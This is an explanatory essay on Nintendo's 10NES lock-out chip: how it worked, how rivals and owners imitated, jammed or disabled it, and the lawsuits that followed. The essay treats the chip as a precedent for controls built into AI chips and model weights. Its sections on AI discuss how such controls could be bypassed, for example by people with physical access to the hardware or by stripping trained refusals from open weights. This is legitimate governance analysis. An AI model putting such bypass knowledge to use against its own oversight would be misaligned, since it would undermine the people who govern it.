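# Console lock-out chips as a precedent for restrictions built into AI hardware and model weights

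## Enforcing a rule through the device itself

A lock-out chip stops a device from running software that the device's maker has not approved. Nintendo put one in the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the home games console it launched in North America in 1985. A cartridge without a matching chip would not play. The lock-out system is called 10NES, after the program its chips run. Rival companies later learned to imitate the chip or interrupt it, and owners found that changing one connection disabled it permanently. Nintendo left the chip out of a later model of the console.

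Researchers now propose something similar for artificial intelligence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for building AI policy directly into the chips that run AI systems. Others would build limits into the AI systems themselves. In each case, one party's rule would sit inside something another party holds. Nintendo tried this with consoles in millions of households, and if the two cases are similar enough, its experience is evidence on whether such a rule can last.

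### Why Nintendo wanted a lock

Around 1980 Atari was the leading maker of home video games. It sold its console at a loss and earned the money back on cartridges. In late 1979 four Atari designers and a music-industry executive founded Activision to sell games for Atari's console independently. Atari sued over trade secrets, copyright, trademarks and patents. According to the technology lawyer Julien Mailland in *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, none of these claims succeeded. Activision agreed to pay royalties in a 1982 settlement, but it stayed in business, and other companies saw that they could publish for the console too.

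The number of Atari games on the market rose from about 100 in June 1982 to more than 400 that December. Publishers made far more cartridges than the public would buy, and shops could not return the surplus to companies that had already folded, so games that had sold for $35 ended up in $5 bins. Home video game revenue in the United States fell from about $3.2 billion in 1983 to about $100 million in 1985. Bad games were only part of the cause. A price war had made home computers as cheap as consoles, and Atari had badly overproduced its own titles. But in 1986 Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, blamed Atari for giving outside developers too much freedom, and said "the market was swamped with rubbish games".

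Nintendo's experience in Asia gave it another reason to use a lock-out chip. Its Japanese console, the Family Computer or Famicom, went on sale in 1983 without one, and unlicensed cartridges spread through Asian markets. Nintendo earned a good deal from licensed cartridges. The arcade company Namco, for example, had agreed to pay it 30% on each game sold, a third of that as a licence fee and the rest for making the cartridge.

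The Los Angeles Times, in *Lawsuits Against Nintendo Go to Heart of the Way Japan Competes* (1989), reported a dispute over whether the chip protected buyers or Nintendo. Nintendo, which then held as much as 80% of the market, maintained that the chip kept out the kind of game that had ruined the business in 1982, and that making every cartridge itself prevented another glut. Two companies descended from Atari were suing it for monopoly. The head of a software publishers' association compared Nintendo to a maker of compact disc players that claimed the right to judge recording artists. The chief executive of Acclaim, a licensed Nintendo publisher, replied that without such control "there would be no business today".

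The licence terms partly support each side. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Rader, 1992), a US appeals court opinion, records that Nintendo allowed each licensee five new NES games a year and barred licensees from putting an NES game on any rival console for two years. The yearly cap guarded against a glut, but the two-year bar did nothing for that or for quality, and its plain effect was to keep games off competing consoles. A publisher had to accept both terms to get a cartridge that worked.

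### Penalty, contract and built-in control

Atari and Nintendo between them used three means of enforcing a rule on use. One is a legal penalty, where a court awards damages or orders the conduct to stop after someone notices that the rule has been broken. Atari tried this against Activision and failed. Nintendo won an injunction against Atari Games, but only after Atari Games had released cartridges containing an imitation of Nintendo's chip.

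A rule can also be enforced by contract. Atari Games had signed Nintendo's licence, including its five-game limit, in December 1987. A contract can set detailed terms in advance, but it binds only those who sign it, and if they break it, the other side must still go to court. Nintendo made these agreements with publishers, so they did not bind the families who bought the consoles.

The 10NES chip was a built-in control, meaning a technical control placed inside a device or model to enforce a rule on whoever holds it. It acted when a player pushed in the cartridge, before any unapproved game could run, whether or not the player had accepted Nintendo's rule or even heard of it. Neither a statute nor a contract can do this, because a statute binds people who never agreed to it but a court can apply it only after a breach, and a contract requires agreement.

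Legal scholars have studied this kind of enforcement since the 1990s. Lessig (1998), in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, argued that behaviour is constrained not only by law, social norms and market prices but also by "architecture", the world as a person finds it. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers whatever they think of the speed limit. Lessig counted software as architecture too. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, thought the comparison incomplete. Software resembles a speed bump in being automated (no human decides each case) and immediate (it prevents the act, where law punishes it later). But he also called software plastic, because a programmer can write almost any rule that can be stated precisely. A chip in the console and another in the cartridge can therefore be programmed to try to distinguish licensed publishers from unlicensed ones, which a wall cannot do.

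Grimmelmann spent much of his article on the drawbacks of this immediacy. People often ignore a legal rule that fits their situation badly, and if everyone concerned is content, no court ever hears of it. They cannot ignore a software rule, so they have to work around it. A judge who sees a bad result can make an exception, but a programmer may never learn that the rule has gone wrong. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) make the related argument that a demand guides conduct in the way law does only while disobedience remains a practical option. They contrast this with a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. The driver is not complying with a rule, because the cart cannot leave the path.

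Their definition covers measures that rule out violations and also measures that make them "unfeasibly difficult". The second description fits a console chip, but how difficult, and for whom, is a question of fact. Grimmelmann was pessimistic, because a hacker who replaces a controlling program with another gains the same absolute power over the activity that the original programmer had, and changing a single bit can make a working program fail completely. Law seldom fails so completely, since the speed limit still applies to everyone else when one motorist gets away with speeding.

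### When the person restricted owns the device

Nintendo's customers owned their consoles and could open them. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) examines the consequences of a similar arrangement with smart cards. These are plastic cards with a small computer inside, which banks, telephone companies and pay-television firms were then giving to customers.

The processor, stored data, keyboard and screen of a desktop computer usually belong to the same party, so for most purposes a defender can treat the machine as a single unit. A smart card divides control among several parties. The cardholder carries the card, but the data inside is controlled by its owner, who may be someone else. The issuer controls the card's operating system, and whoever runs the terminal that reads the card controls everything that passes in or out. Each split creates an attack that would make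 no sense on an undivided machine. A customer who stores private notes on a card has no motive to break into it. But if the card stores electronic cash, the customer holds the card while the bank owns the balance, and a customer who can change the balance can create money.

Schneier and Shostack gave two reasons why a card's holder is a dangerous attacker. The card has to protect its contents with very little control over its surroundings, and the holder can take it to a laboratory, try any experiment he likes, and destroy as many cards as he needs to learn how they work. A thief has less opportunity, because he has to finish before the owner misses the card. Schneier and Shostack reported that attacks by cardholders had been particularly successful against pay-television cards. The customer keeps both the card and the set-top box at home, and the two parts, which are supposed to represent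 different interests, may end up working together for the customer.

The NES had the same arrangement. Nintendo wrote the rule, made the chips in the console and the cartridge, and sold both to customers, so a rival company could buy as many of the chips as it wanted in a toy shop.

This structural argument covers who will attack and with what advantages, but not how long the attack will take. Atari Games peeled the chips layer by layer and examined them under a microscope, but at first could not decipher enough of the program to replicate it. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, returned to the 1999 paper when a group of hackers claimed to have obtained secret keys from Sony's console. He wrote that the paper's lessons were general and doubted that anyone could build a hack-proof computer, "especially when the system is physically in the hands of the hackers". That is an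 expert's judgement in a short blog post, and a maker may not need a hack-proof device if the lock holds for the years in which the product sells.

Schneier and Shostack thought that making individual attacks harder, for instance through better tamper resistance, was less effective than removing the split between cardholder and data owner. If the same person fills both roles, attacks by one on the other cease to matter. Their telephone card example shows another remedy, which is to keep the valuable data off the card. If a card stores credit, its holder has a reason to alter that credit. If it stores only a long account number and the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers, the card holds much less worth altering, though thieves may still guess or steal numbers.

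### Three places to enforce a rule on AI

The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it large quantities of data while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights, until the model does its task well. A big training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. When the trained model is run, the weights stay fixed, and chips use them to compute an answer to a user's question. An AI chip is a processor designed for this arithmetic, which consists largely of multiplying and adding many numbers at once, and the most powerful ones are in data centres. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can easily copy it, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can open but cannot duplicate.

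A deployment restriction is a rule on who may run an AI system, where, at what scale or for what purpose. Examples include a licence term against military use and a limit on how many copies of a model a customer may run at once. Rules on training are separate, although the same chips are used to train and run models, and some proposals cover both kinds of rule.

A provider can enforce the rule on its own server. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the provider keeps the weights and the machines and can decline a request or close an account. This is like the telephone card with the account number. Users can still lie about who they are and what they want, but they don't have the device that enforces the rule, so they cannot take it apart in a laboratory.

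Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. Any built-in control has to be in those weights, for example as a trained tendency to decline certain requests, so the holder can alter it too. Such a control is harder to protect than one on a smart card, because Schneier and Shostack's attacker had to pay for the cards he destroyed, while a spoiled copy of a file costs nothing to replace.

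The third place to enforce a rule is the chip. A control in the chip or related hardware that verifies or enforces a rule on use is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. These mechanisms are appealing because hosting a model on the provider's server is enough only if the provider made the rule. When a government restricts what the provider itself may run, the machines are again held by a party that may want to cheat, this time in a data centre. CNAS had cases like this in mind: enforcing export controls on chips and, later, the terms of international agreements.

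Different parties can set the rules even on the same chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design in which anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold that power. An owner who sets the rules, perhaps to prove something to a customer, has little reason to attack the chip, but an owner bound by foreign governments' rules may have a strong reason to. Mechanisms also differ in purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty of them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Only some of the enforcement mechanisms would work as the 10NES did, by preventing a prohibited use. Monitoring and verification supply evidence and leave the consequence to a court, a regulator or a treaty partner.

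The owner's physical access remains a problem for all of them. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of the necessary security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise warns that untrusted parties may control a chip's surroundings, and suggests physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident security cameras. Nintendo could not have monitored the roughly eleven million NES consoles sold in the United States by early 1989 this way, but a few large data centres are easier to watch.

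*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older AI chips would keep running for years with limited or no guarantees after new ones gained such controls. Nintendo had the same problem, since the lock-out chip in its American console had no effect on the Famicoms it had already sold in Japan.

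## What the Nintendo lock-out chip checked

Nintendo applied for a US patent on the design of the 10NES in December 1985 and received patent 4,799,635 in January 1989. The patent is titled *System for determining authenticity of an external memory*, where "external memory" means a cartridge or disk that the user plugs into a machine. In the patent, software is authentic if it is "genuine and authorized for use" in that machine.

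A patent describes what an inventor claims, and the product may differ. For the chips Nintendo actually sold there is also reverse engineering, which means working out a design from the finished article. The programmer Segher (2010), in *The weird and wonderful CIC*, reconstructed the chip's instruction set from old data sheets, patents and photographs of the silicon, and published a commented version of its program. (CIC, for Checking Integrated Circuit, is Nintendo's name for the chip.)

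### Two chips running one program

The console and the licensed cartridge contain the same chip, a 4-bit microcontroller, which is a very small computer that handles four binary digits at a time. Its program takes up 512 bytes in the American version, about as much as 85 words of English. A single electrical connection on each chip sets whether it acts as the lock, in the console, or the key, in the cartridge. NESdev Wiki's *CIC lockout chip* and the patent give opposite wirings for that connection, but the logic is the same either way.

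When the player switches on the power, the lock holds the console's main processor and picture chip in reset, so they execute nothing. It then resets the key so that the lock and the key start their program at the same moment. They stay in step because they run the same program on the same clock, which is inside the console and ticks four million times a second. Segher found that where the lock and the key follow different branches of the program, the programmers made both branches take the same number of cycles.

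The lock next chooses one of 16 possible sequences and sends its choice to the key. The choice is roughly random because it depends on how long a small electrical component takes to discharge. From then on, each chip computes both the bits it should send and the bits it should receive. Two wires carry the bits, one in each direction. If an incoming bit differs from the computed one, the lock resets the console. The key makes the same comparison, but it can reset anything only through the lock.

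The patent divides the checking into two stages. In the first, the chips exchange numbers and the results of a calculation on them while the main processor is still in reset. If the results match, the lock chip releases the processor and the game starts. The second stage repeats for as long as the console is on. Random numbers select which of several formulas the chips use, and a single mismatch stops the game. A correct result at the wrong time also counts as a failure.

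After a failed check, the lock switches the reset line on and off about once a second. If the cartridge has no key, the console therefore keeps restarting and the game can't be played.

### A simplified exchange

The simplified example below uses decimal digits where the real chips use bits, and an invented rule much easier than Nintendo's. Both chips store the rule "add the last two digits and keep the final digit of the sum". The lock picks 4 and 7 as a starting pair and sends them to the key. Each chip computes the whole sequence on its own, and they take turns sending.

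| Turn | What both chips compute | Who sends it | Who compares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 7 = 11, so 1 | Lock | Key |
| 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | Key | Lock |
| 3 | 1 + 8 = 9 | Lock | Key |
| 4 | 8 + 9 = 17, so 7 | Key | Lock |
| 5 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 | Lock | Key |
| 6 | 7 + 6 = 13, so 3 | Key | Lock |

A cartridge with no chip sends nothing at turn 2, when the lock has computed 8, so the console resets. A chip that sent random digits would have one chance in ten of passing turn 2 and one in a thousand of passing all three of the key's turns. A recording of the key's answers (8, 7, 3) would work only if the lock generated 4 and 7 again. If it generated 2 and 5, the correct answers would be 2, 1 and 1.

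Anyone who saw a few digits could guess this rule. Nintendo meant its own rule to be harder to guess. Rader's appeals court opinion describes its output as "a purely arbitrary data stream", which Nintendo's programmers had produced by arranging instructions in a way the console did not require. The stream showed only that the sender could produce it.

The check did not depend on the game, so all six digits in the table would stay the same if the cartridge held a different one. The game was stored in separate memory chips on the same circuit board, and those chips connected to the console's main processor and picture chip. The key exchanged data only with the lock, and neither chip read any part of the game.

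### Token, authenticity and acceptability

A control like this one could verify any of three facts, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a token is present, a token being an object or code that only an approved party should have. The second is that the content is authentic, meaning it is exactly what the approving party approved. The third is that the content is acceptable, meaning it meets the standard the rule exists to uphold. For Nintendo, an acceptable game would be one that works and is not bad.

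Parking permits show the difference. A permit on the windscreen is a token. An attendant who compares the registration number on the permit with the one on the car also confirms that the permit belongs to that car, but he learns nothing about whether the brakes work.

The 10NES checked only that the cartridge contained the right chip. The patent's title refers to determining authenticity, but the first of its 13 claims describes a comparison between two processors that does not use the game as an input. Nintendo's lawyers wrote in the patent that a cartridge holding copies of a game's memory chips would fail unless it also had the same hardware as the key chip, so even an exact copy of a licensed game could fail. By the same logic, any game would pass if its cartridge had the chip. The patent recommends custom chips that are "difficult to obtain normally", so the protection depended on keeping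 the chip scarce.

One version in the patent separates the key from the program even more clearly. It puts the key chip in a floppy disk's plastic case and the program on the magnetic sheet inside, so someone could write a different program onto the sheet without changing the key.

*Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, classes the protection of game cartridges as "accessory control". The term suits the 10NES, which controlled which add-ons worked with the console, regardless of what they contained.

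To verify authenticity, Nintendo would have needed to tie the approval to the program itself. The usual method is a digital signature, a number that the maker computes from the whole program using a secret key. If anyone alters the program, the number no longer matches. Later consoles use signed software, but Nicole Express, in *the center point can not hold*, gives two obstacles to doing so in the 1980s: cryptography would have got the console classified as a munition, and the 1.7 MHz main processor would have struggled with the arithmetic. Even a signature would have shown only that Nintendo had approved this exact program, and someone would still have had to play the game to judge its quality.

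### Approval happened somewhere else

Somebody working for Nintendo or on its behalf did this job before the cartridge existed. In Mailland's account, a developer that had passed Nintendo's vetting handed over the code of its game. Nintendo added the key, manufactured the cartridge under the developer's name and passed it back for the developer to sell. Rader records that the developer bought these cartridges from Nintendo. Altice (2015) adds in *Entertainment System*, a chapter on the console's hardware, that the licence rules covered the content of games as well as their manufacture.

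Nintendo had decided whether to approve a game months before a player inserted the cartridge, and the chip served as evidence of that approval. A key in a cartridge showed that Nintendo had approved the game only while Nintendo controlled the supply of keys and put them only in games it had approved. The control therefore depended as much on Nintendo's manufacturing monopoly as on the chip's program.

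In *The Nintendo Entertainment System and the 10NES Chip*, O'Donnell (2011) draws on patents, court cases and companies' filings with the US financial regulator, using the console to study the networks of firms that structure the games industry. He argues that these networks did much to give the industry its present shape, and that they have become less accessible and less interoperable as it has matured. On this view, the lock-out chip is one component of a licensing system. This also fits how the lock worked, since the licences and factory orders supplied the rule that the chip enforced.

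Control of the tokens also let Nintendo limit the supply of games it had already approved. During an industry-wide chip shortage in 1988, the American release of Nintendo's own *Zelda II* came months late, and some licensees waited a year or more. Altice quotes an October 1988 magazine report that a publisher ordering 500,000 copies of a game might receive as few as 50,000. Some publishers said Nintendo was deliberately holding back supply to inflate demand. The accusation is hard to settle because the shortage was real, but publishers had no other source of working cartridges, so they could not have protected themselves if it was true.

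Some proposals for AI chips also rely on a token, a digital operating licence that must be renewed or the chip stops or slows down. A valid licence would show that somebody had granted permission, but recognising a forbidden computation on the chip would be a separate and harder task.

### Wrong results from a working check

An unapproved game could run on the console by using the key in a licensed cartridge. An Australian company sold NES games in cartridges that had no key of their own but had a slot on top for a licensed game. The wires for the lock-out chip ran through to the licensed cartridge, while the console read the unapproved game. When the lock sent its bits, the genuine key returned the right ones, and the game started. *Inside the Super Nintendo cartridges* (Sanglard, 2024) describes an unsanctioned game for Nintendo's next console, the Super Nintendo, that worked the same way.

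The 10NES worked correctly and detected a genuine chip. Making the key much harder to copy would not have affected this product, because nobody had copied the key. To block the product, the lock would have had to check the game itself.

The opposite error is a licensed game that will not play. The NES held cartridges in a spring-loaded connector whose contacts could bend or corrode. A poor contact on a line to the game memory would spoil the game in any console, but the lock-out chips also needed good contacts on four more lines, for the clock, the reset signal and the data in each direction. If a data line failed for an instant, the received bits would not match the computed ones. In the patent's main version, one mismatch stops a game in progress. The patent also describes a variant that checks a fixed number of times and then stops checking until the player switches the console off. This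 would have avoided interrupting the player in the middle of a game, but a genuine key would have been necessary only at the beginning.

Even with clean contacts, a game could fail to start. According to NESdev Wiki, a player who inserted a cartridge while the console was on had to press reset before the game would work, because the chips in the console and cartridge had not started together.

Altice points out that a failed exchange between the chips looked exactly like a bad connector. The console restarted repeatedly, with no message to say whether the game, the hardware or the player was at fault, so players could not have counted the false rejections. The patent describes a possible message, in which the screen would alternate between black and the game's title to inform the player that the cartridge was not authentic. For an owner with dirty contacts and a licensed game, this would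 have been worse than no message, because it would have wrongly identified the game as counterfeit. A mismatch shows that the right bits did not arrive, which can happen for several reasons.

O'Donnell (2009), in *Production Protection to Copy(right) Protection*, argues that early consoles had already imposed by force much of what modern digital rights management (technical limits on how people use software, music and films) attempts. Altice quotes him as also saying that the chip changed what players understood and expected. Altice accepts that it changed licensing and served as a model for later protection, but doubts the claim about players, few of whom knew the chips existed. Altice seems right, since people can hardly resist a rule, or learn to accept it, if they experience it only as a machine that sometimes doesn't work.

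### A second purpose for the same chip

Nintendo also used the chip to divide the world into sales regions. Chips for different regions ran different programs, so a key from one region produced the wrong bits for a lock from another. ConsoleMods' *NES:Disabling CIC Chip* lists four versions of the console's chip: one for the North American television standard, one for Asia and Hong Kong, and two for countries using PAL, the European standard.

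There was some technical reason to separate America from Europe. American televisions redrew the picture 60 times a second and most European ones 50 times, so a game written for one could run at the wrong speed on the other. This does not explain why Europe had two incompatible versions of the chip, since both served the same television standard. As a result, an official cartridge could make an official console restart endlessly, just as an unlicensed game did.

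The lock could produce only two results, a match or a mismatch. At first its only purpose was to keep out unapproved games, and a mismatch on clean contacts meant that the cartridge had no proper key. After Nintendo added regions, a mismatch could also mean that Nintendo had made the cartridge but sold it in a different region from the console. Rejecting such a cartridge was a false rejection under the lock's original purpose.

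It also gave a new group of people a reason to get round the chip. Sanglard (2023), in *10NES*, recalls waiting in France for the Super Nintendo version of *Street Fighter II*. By his account it came out in Japan in June 1992 and in North America in July, but reached France only on 17 December. Meanwhile French magazines advertised imported copies for 595 francs and an adapter for another 199, when the console cost 1,290. The adapter took both an imported and a local cartridge, and the console ran the imported game while its lock exchanged bits with the key in the local cartridge.

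The adapter also relied on a borrowed chip, but the customer had a different motive. He wanted to play a licensed game that Nintendo had already earned money from, and he would not have needed an adapter if Nintendo had kept to its original purpose. But the same adapter could supply a genuine key for an unapproved game just as easily.

Nintendo did not always use the chip to separate regions. Sanglard notes that the Japanese and North American versions of the Super Nintendo had identical lock-out chips, and that only the shape of the plastic stopped one region's cartridges from being used in the other's console. American cartridges were too wide for the Japanese slot, and two rails inside the American console stopped Japanese cartridges from going all the way in. Anyone with a screwdriver could get around this by taking the case off, though the lock-out chip would still check for a key.

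## How the chip was imitated, interrupted, disabled and finally dropped

The import adapter and the Australian cartridge both borrowed a genuine key, so Nintendo's lock kept working as designed. Atari Games instead built a chip that imitated the key. Several smaller companies made cartridges that jammed the lock electrically, and owners opened their consoles and disabled it. Nintendo eventually released a redesigned NES without a lock.

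The dates of these events don't fit well with the idea that people found more and more ways past the chip until Nintendo gave up on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Atari Games tries to work out the chip's program and fails |
| Early 1988 | Atari Games gets a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office |
| December 1988 | Atari Games sues Nintendo, and its subsidiary Tengen announces unlicensed cartridges |
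| October 1990 | From about this date, new consoles may refuse another company's jamming cartridges |
| March 1991 | A judge orders Tengen to stop selling its NES games |
| September 1992 | An appeals court upholds the order |
| October 1993 | Nintendo releases the NES-101, which has no lock |
| March 1994 | Atari Games and Nintendo settle |
| September 1997 | Date of the earliest known guide for NES owners on disabling the lock |

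### Tengen's imitation key

Atari Games, the arcade half of the old Atari, sold home games under the name Tengen. In 1986 its engineers tried to recover the chip's program by studying the signals between lock and key and by examining the chip under a microscope, but both methods failed. The company had become a Nintendo licensee by early 1988, when it tried another way to get the program.

Nintendo had registered its copyright in the 10NES program, so the Copyright Office held a copy. The Office's rules allowed a lawyer to obtain a copy of a registered work for use in an actual or prospective lawsuit. Atari Games' lawyer applied, saying the company was the defendant in an infringement case in northern California and would use the copy only for that case. According to Rader's appeals court opinion, no such case existed. The two companies were business partners at the time. Atari Games sued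 Nintendo that December, and Nintendo did not sue for infringement until November 1989. In 1991 the Office changed its form to require supporting documents because it had noticed that a lawyer could claim a dispute that didn't exist.

The engineers still had to peel more chips and examine them under the microscope. They wrote out by hand the ones and zeros they could see and used the Copyright Office's text to correct their mistakes. Then they wrote their own program, the Rabbit. It ran on a different, faster processor, so it had to include pauses to stay in time with Nintendo's lock. Its programming language and individual instructions also differed from Nintendo's, but it sent the console the same signals as a genuine key.

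By then Atari Games also had a commercial grievance. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the company had licences for three games, *Pac-Man*, *Gauntlet* and *R.B.I. Baseball*, and that one of its executives complained of getting "only a small fraction of the games we want". The company put its losses from short supply at $30 million to $35 million. A working key let Atari Games make as many cartridges as it liked, free of Nintendo's yearly limit and its ban on releasing the same game for rival consoles.

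In *Breaking the console*, an engineer's history of console security, Prado writes that the chip was reverse-engineered "relatively quickly". Mailland dates the break to 1989, although Nicole Express reports that Tengen announced its own cartridges in December 1988. On either date, the lock had held for at least three years after the console's American launch, against a company that made its own chips and had been trying to break it since 1986. Atari Games lied to the Copyright Office, and nobody can know how much longer the lock would have held if it hadn't. In 2010, Segher recovered the program from the chip itself with the help of photographs of the silicon.

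Once the Rabbit worked, Nintendo had no good way to block it. As Prado points out, the system had no secret key in the modern sense. The console and cartridge chips ran the same program, and the protection depended on nobody outside Nintendo knowing it. All genuine key chips for one region therefore gave the same answers, so a console that refused a perfect imitation would also have refused the cartridges of Nintendo's own licensees. NESWorld's *Atari Games Corp. vs. Nintendo of America (1991)* (1997) reproduces a summary of the 1991 court order, in which Atari Games says that its cartridges should keep working unless Nintendo was willing to block its own games too.

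An imitation that good had to include more than the console checked at the time. If the Rabbit left out some behaviour of the key that the lock did not check, Nintendo could start checking it in new consoles, and Tengen's cartridges would fail while genuine ones passed. So Atari Games copied features it did not yet need, which made sense as engineering but damaged its case in court.

### What the courts decided

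In March 1991, District Judge Fern Smith issued the first order, a preliminary injunction that barred further sales of Tengen's NES games until the trial. She found it highly likely that Nintendo would win its copyright case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*. More than two years had passed since Tengen's announcement, and Nicole Express notes that the games had therefore been on the market for much of the console's most popular period, for anyone who could find them.

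Atari Games appealed, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, upheld the injunction in September 1992. Judge Rader's opinion separated the idea of the 10NES from its expression, because copyright covers only expression. Anyone could use the idea of generating a stream of data to unlock a console, but copyright protected the particular arrangement of instructions that Nintendo's programmers had chosen. Nintendo's experts testified that there were many other ways to write a program to unlock the console, so protecting this one did not give Nintendo a monopoly over the idea.

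The court found two likely infringements. The first was the copy Atari Games obtained from the Copyright Office, which it had no right to because it had no reasonable expectation of a lawsuit when it applied. The second was the Rabbit itself, which resembled the 10NES more than it needed to. A genuine key shuts down if it receives a wrong message from the lock, and so did the Rabbit, although this is not needed to open the lock. The Rabbit also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its key program in 1987. Atari Games replied that it needed these features to remain compatible with future consoles, but the court declined to excuse copying on the basis of possible future changes.

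The opinion went against Nintendo on reverse engineering. Judge Smith had treated the copies that engineers make while studying a program as infringing, but the appeals court held that someone who lawfully has a chip may peel it, transcribe the program and analyse it to understand the ideas inside. The court called this fair use, an exception to copyright. The exception covered Atari Games' work before it got the Copyright Office text but not its later work, because fair use requires an authorised copy.

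Atari Games also argued that Nintendo was misusing its copyright by making licensees keep their games off other machines for two years. The court did not decide whether this was misuse, because the defence is equitable and so open only to a party that has itself behaved properly, and Atari Games had lied to a government office.

The case went back to the district court in 1993. Patent Arcade's *Case: Atari v. Nintendo* summarises the rulings. Nintendo claimed copyright in the stream of signals, which it called "data songs". The judge held that copyright did not cover the signals because they were data, not a program. Atari Games could copy any parts of the 10NES it needed to send the right signals to existing consoles, but not parts it wanted only for future consoles. The judge reasoned that a manufacturer deserves some lead time with a new product before rivals can match it.

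Under these rulings, a company that had studied the chips honestly and copied only what it needed could have made a compatible key without infringing Nintendo's copyright, but it would still have faced the patent. The court found that the Rabbit infringed the patent too. Atari Games made only one of the two devices that the patent's first claim requires, but it was liable for contributing to infringement because the Rabbit had no use except with an NES. Atari Games then argued that the patent was invalid because the invention was obvious. An earlier patent had described electronic keys for game software, and reset circuits were common by then. The judge thought this argument would probably succeed at trial, but two months later an eight-member jury rejected it.

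Before Nintendo could enforce that result, a court still had to decide whether it had misused its patent and whether it had broken antitrust law. No court decided either question in this case, because the companies settled in March 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported that they agreed to dismiss all claims, including the judgments Nintendo had already won. Nintendo received payments of undisclosed size and licences to some of Atari Games' patents, and Atari Games became a Nintendo licensee again.

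The chip delayed Tengen, and after it failed Nintendo relied on the law. Legal action was practical because Tengen was a company with a known address and goods in shops. It would have been hopeless against families who opened their consoles and disabled the chip themselves.

### Cartridges that jammed the lock

Tengen's method was expensive. Companies with less money found that they could stop the lock working for a moment instead of giving it the right answers. Their cartridges contained a small circuit that sent the lock a voltage outside its normal range as the console started. This froze the lock, so it could not reset the console and the game ran. NESdev Wiki lists Camerica, Color Dreams, American Video Entertainment and American Game Carts as companies that used this method. Engineers now call this kind of attack fault injection, and Prado describes the NES version as an early and crude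 example.

According to Nicole Express, Tengen seems to have known in 1988 about the option of shocking the chip and rejected it, partly because the shock might in theory damage the customer's console and leave Atari Games to pay for it.

Unlike the Rabbit, these cartridges gave Nintendo something it could block without also blocking licensed games, because a genuine key never sends such a voltage. Nintendo protected some of the chip's connections with diodes, which restrict the direction of current, and this defeated Color Dreams' early design. Camerica's *Micro Machines*, from 1992, got at the chip through a connection that the diodes left exposed.

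These revisions affected only consoles made afterwards, because the NES had no network connection through which Nintendo could alter the millions already in people's homes. The revisions still hurt American Video Entertainment (AVE), which the chip manufacturer Macronix set up around February 1990. *American Video Entertainment* (Nielsen, 2002) draws on interviews with the company's former staff. According to AVE's president, Macronix had first offered to make memory chips for Nintendo's cartridges, and Nintendo had replied that it approved only Japanese suppliers. AVE sold its games cheaply, and its president said he could charge under $20 and still make a large profit. But the company soon had to remove "100% compatible" from its boxes and warn customers that a game might not work in a console bought after October 1990.

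The same revisions affected Mark, a British hobbyist who later wrote a guide to disabling the lock. Two unlicensed games he owned, *Action 52* and *Crystal Mines*, would not run on his American console. His experience is useful evidence because, unlike AVE, he had nothing to gain from a lawsuit. AVE sued Nintendo for $105 million under antitrust law in January 1991, alleging that Nintendo used a secret lock-out system to ruin AVE and did not tell buyers that only Nintendo's own cartridges would work. A Nintendo vice president called the charges "baseless", according to an Associated Press report reproduced by NESWorld.

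AVE also had trouble getting its games into shops. Its president told a television programme that none of the twenty leading toy stores carried them. Nielsen writes that Nintendo sent retailers a letter threatening to refuse their orders if they stocked unlicensed games, and that Nintendo denied sending it. The denial may be true, since shops that depended on Nintendo might not have needed a letter. Nintendo's revisions had also given them a good reason to avoid unlicensed games, even if some copies still worked, because a game could fail on a customer's new console.

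*Computer game cartridge security circuit* (Lui and Wong, 1991), a patent assigned to Macronix, describes a circuit that imitates the approval signal, using a copy of the console's reset signal to get the timing right. AVE used a chip based on the patent. According to NESdev Wiki, the circuit probably could not work as described, and may succeed only by accidentally freezing the lock.

These designs depended on the console having a working lock-out chip. Nicole Express found a switch on a *Micro Machines* cartridge and explains that in a console without the chip, the circuit would keep drawing a large current until some part failed. ConsoleMods mentions reports of similar cartridges overheating in consoles whose owners had disabled the chip.

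### A change inside the console

All the methods so far put something in the cartridge, so the customer did not need to know that a lock existed. Disabling the lock took more effort, since somebody had to open the console and modify its circuit board, but the owner could then use any cartridge, including one with no chip.

The change works because the console and the cartridge contain the same chip, and one connection determines whether it acts as a lock or a key. If the owner alters that connection in the console, both chips act as keys. *Disabling the NES "Lockout Chip"* (Mark, 1997) quotes a Nintendo patent on the result: "an unstable state takes place and no operations are performed at all". Without a lock to trigger a reset, the main processor starts and runs whatever cartridge is in the slot.

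The change is permanent in the sense that an owner only has to make it once for it to work with every game. The owner could undo it by restoring the connection, but Nintendo had no way to access a console after selling it and so could not reverse the change.

Engineers say a control fails open if the device still works after someone disables the control, and fails closed if the device then stops. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, releasing in a power cut, but a bank would choose a vault lock that fails closed and stays shut.

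The 10NES checked keys strictly, but the lock chip could block a game only by sending a reset signal, and the console ran whenever that signal was absent. The NES therefore failed open, allowing unauthorized games to run, when an owner made the lock chip act as a key or when a cartridge froze it.

The chip did not fail open in every case, though. ConsoleMods warns that the console will not start if an owner simply takes the chip off the board, because the chip also generates the reset signal that the console needs when the player switches it on or presses the reset button. A smaller change left the console working because it did not remove that signal. A few rare Nintendo competition cartridges also rely on a signal from the chip and may not work once an owner has bypassed it.

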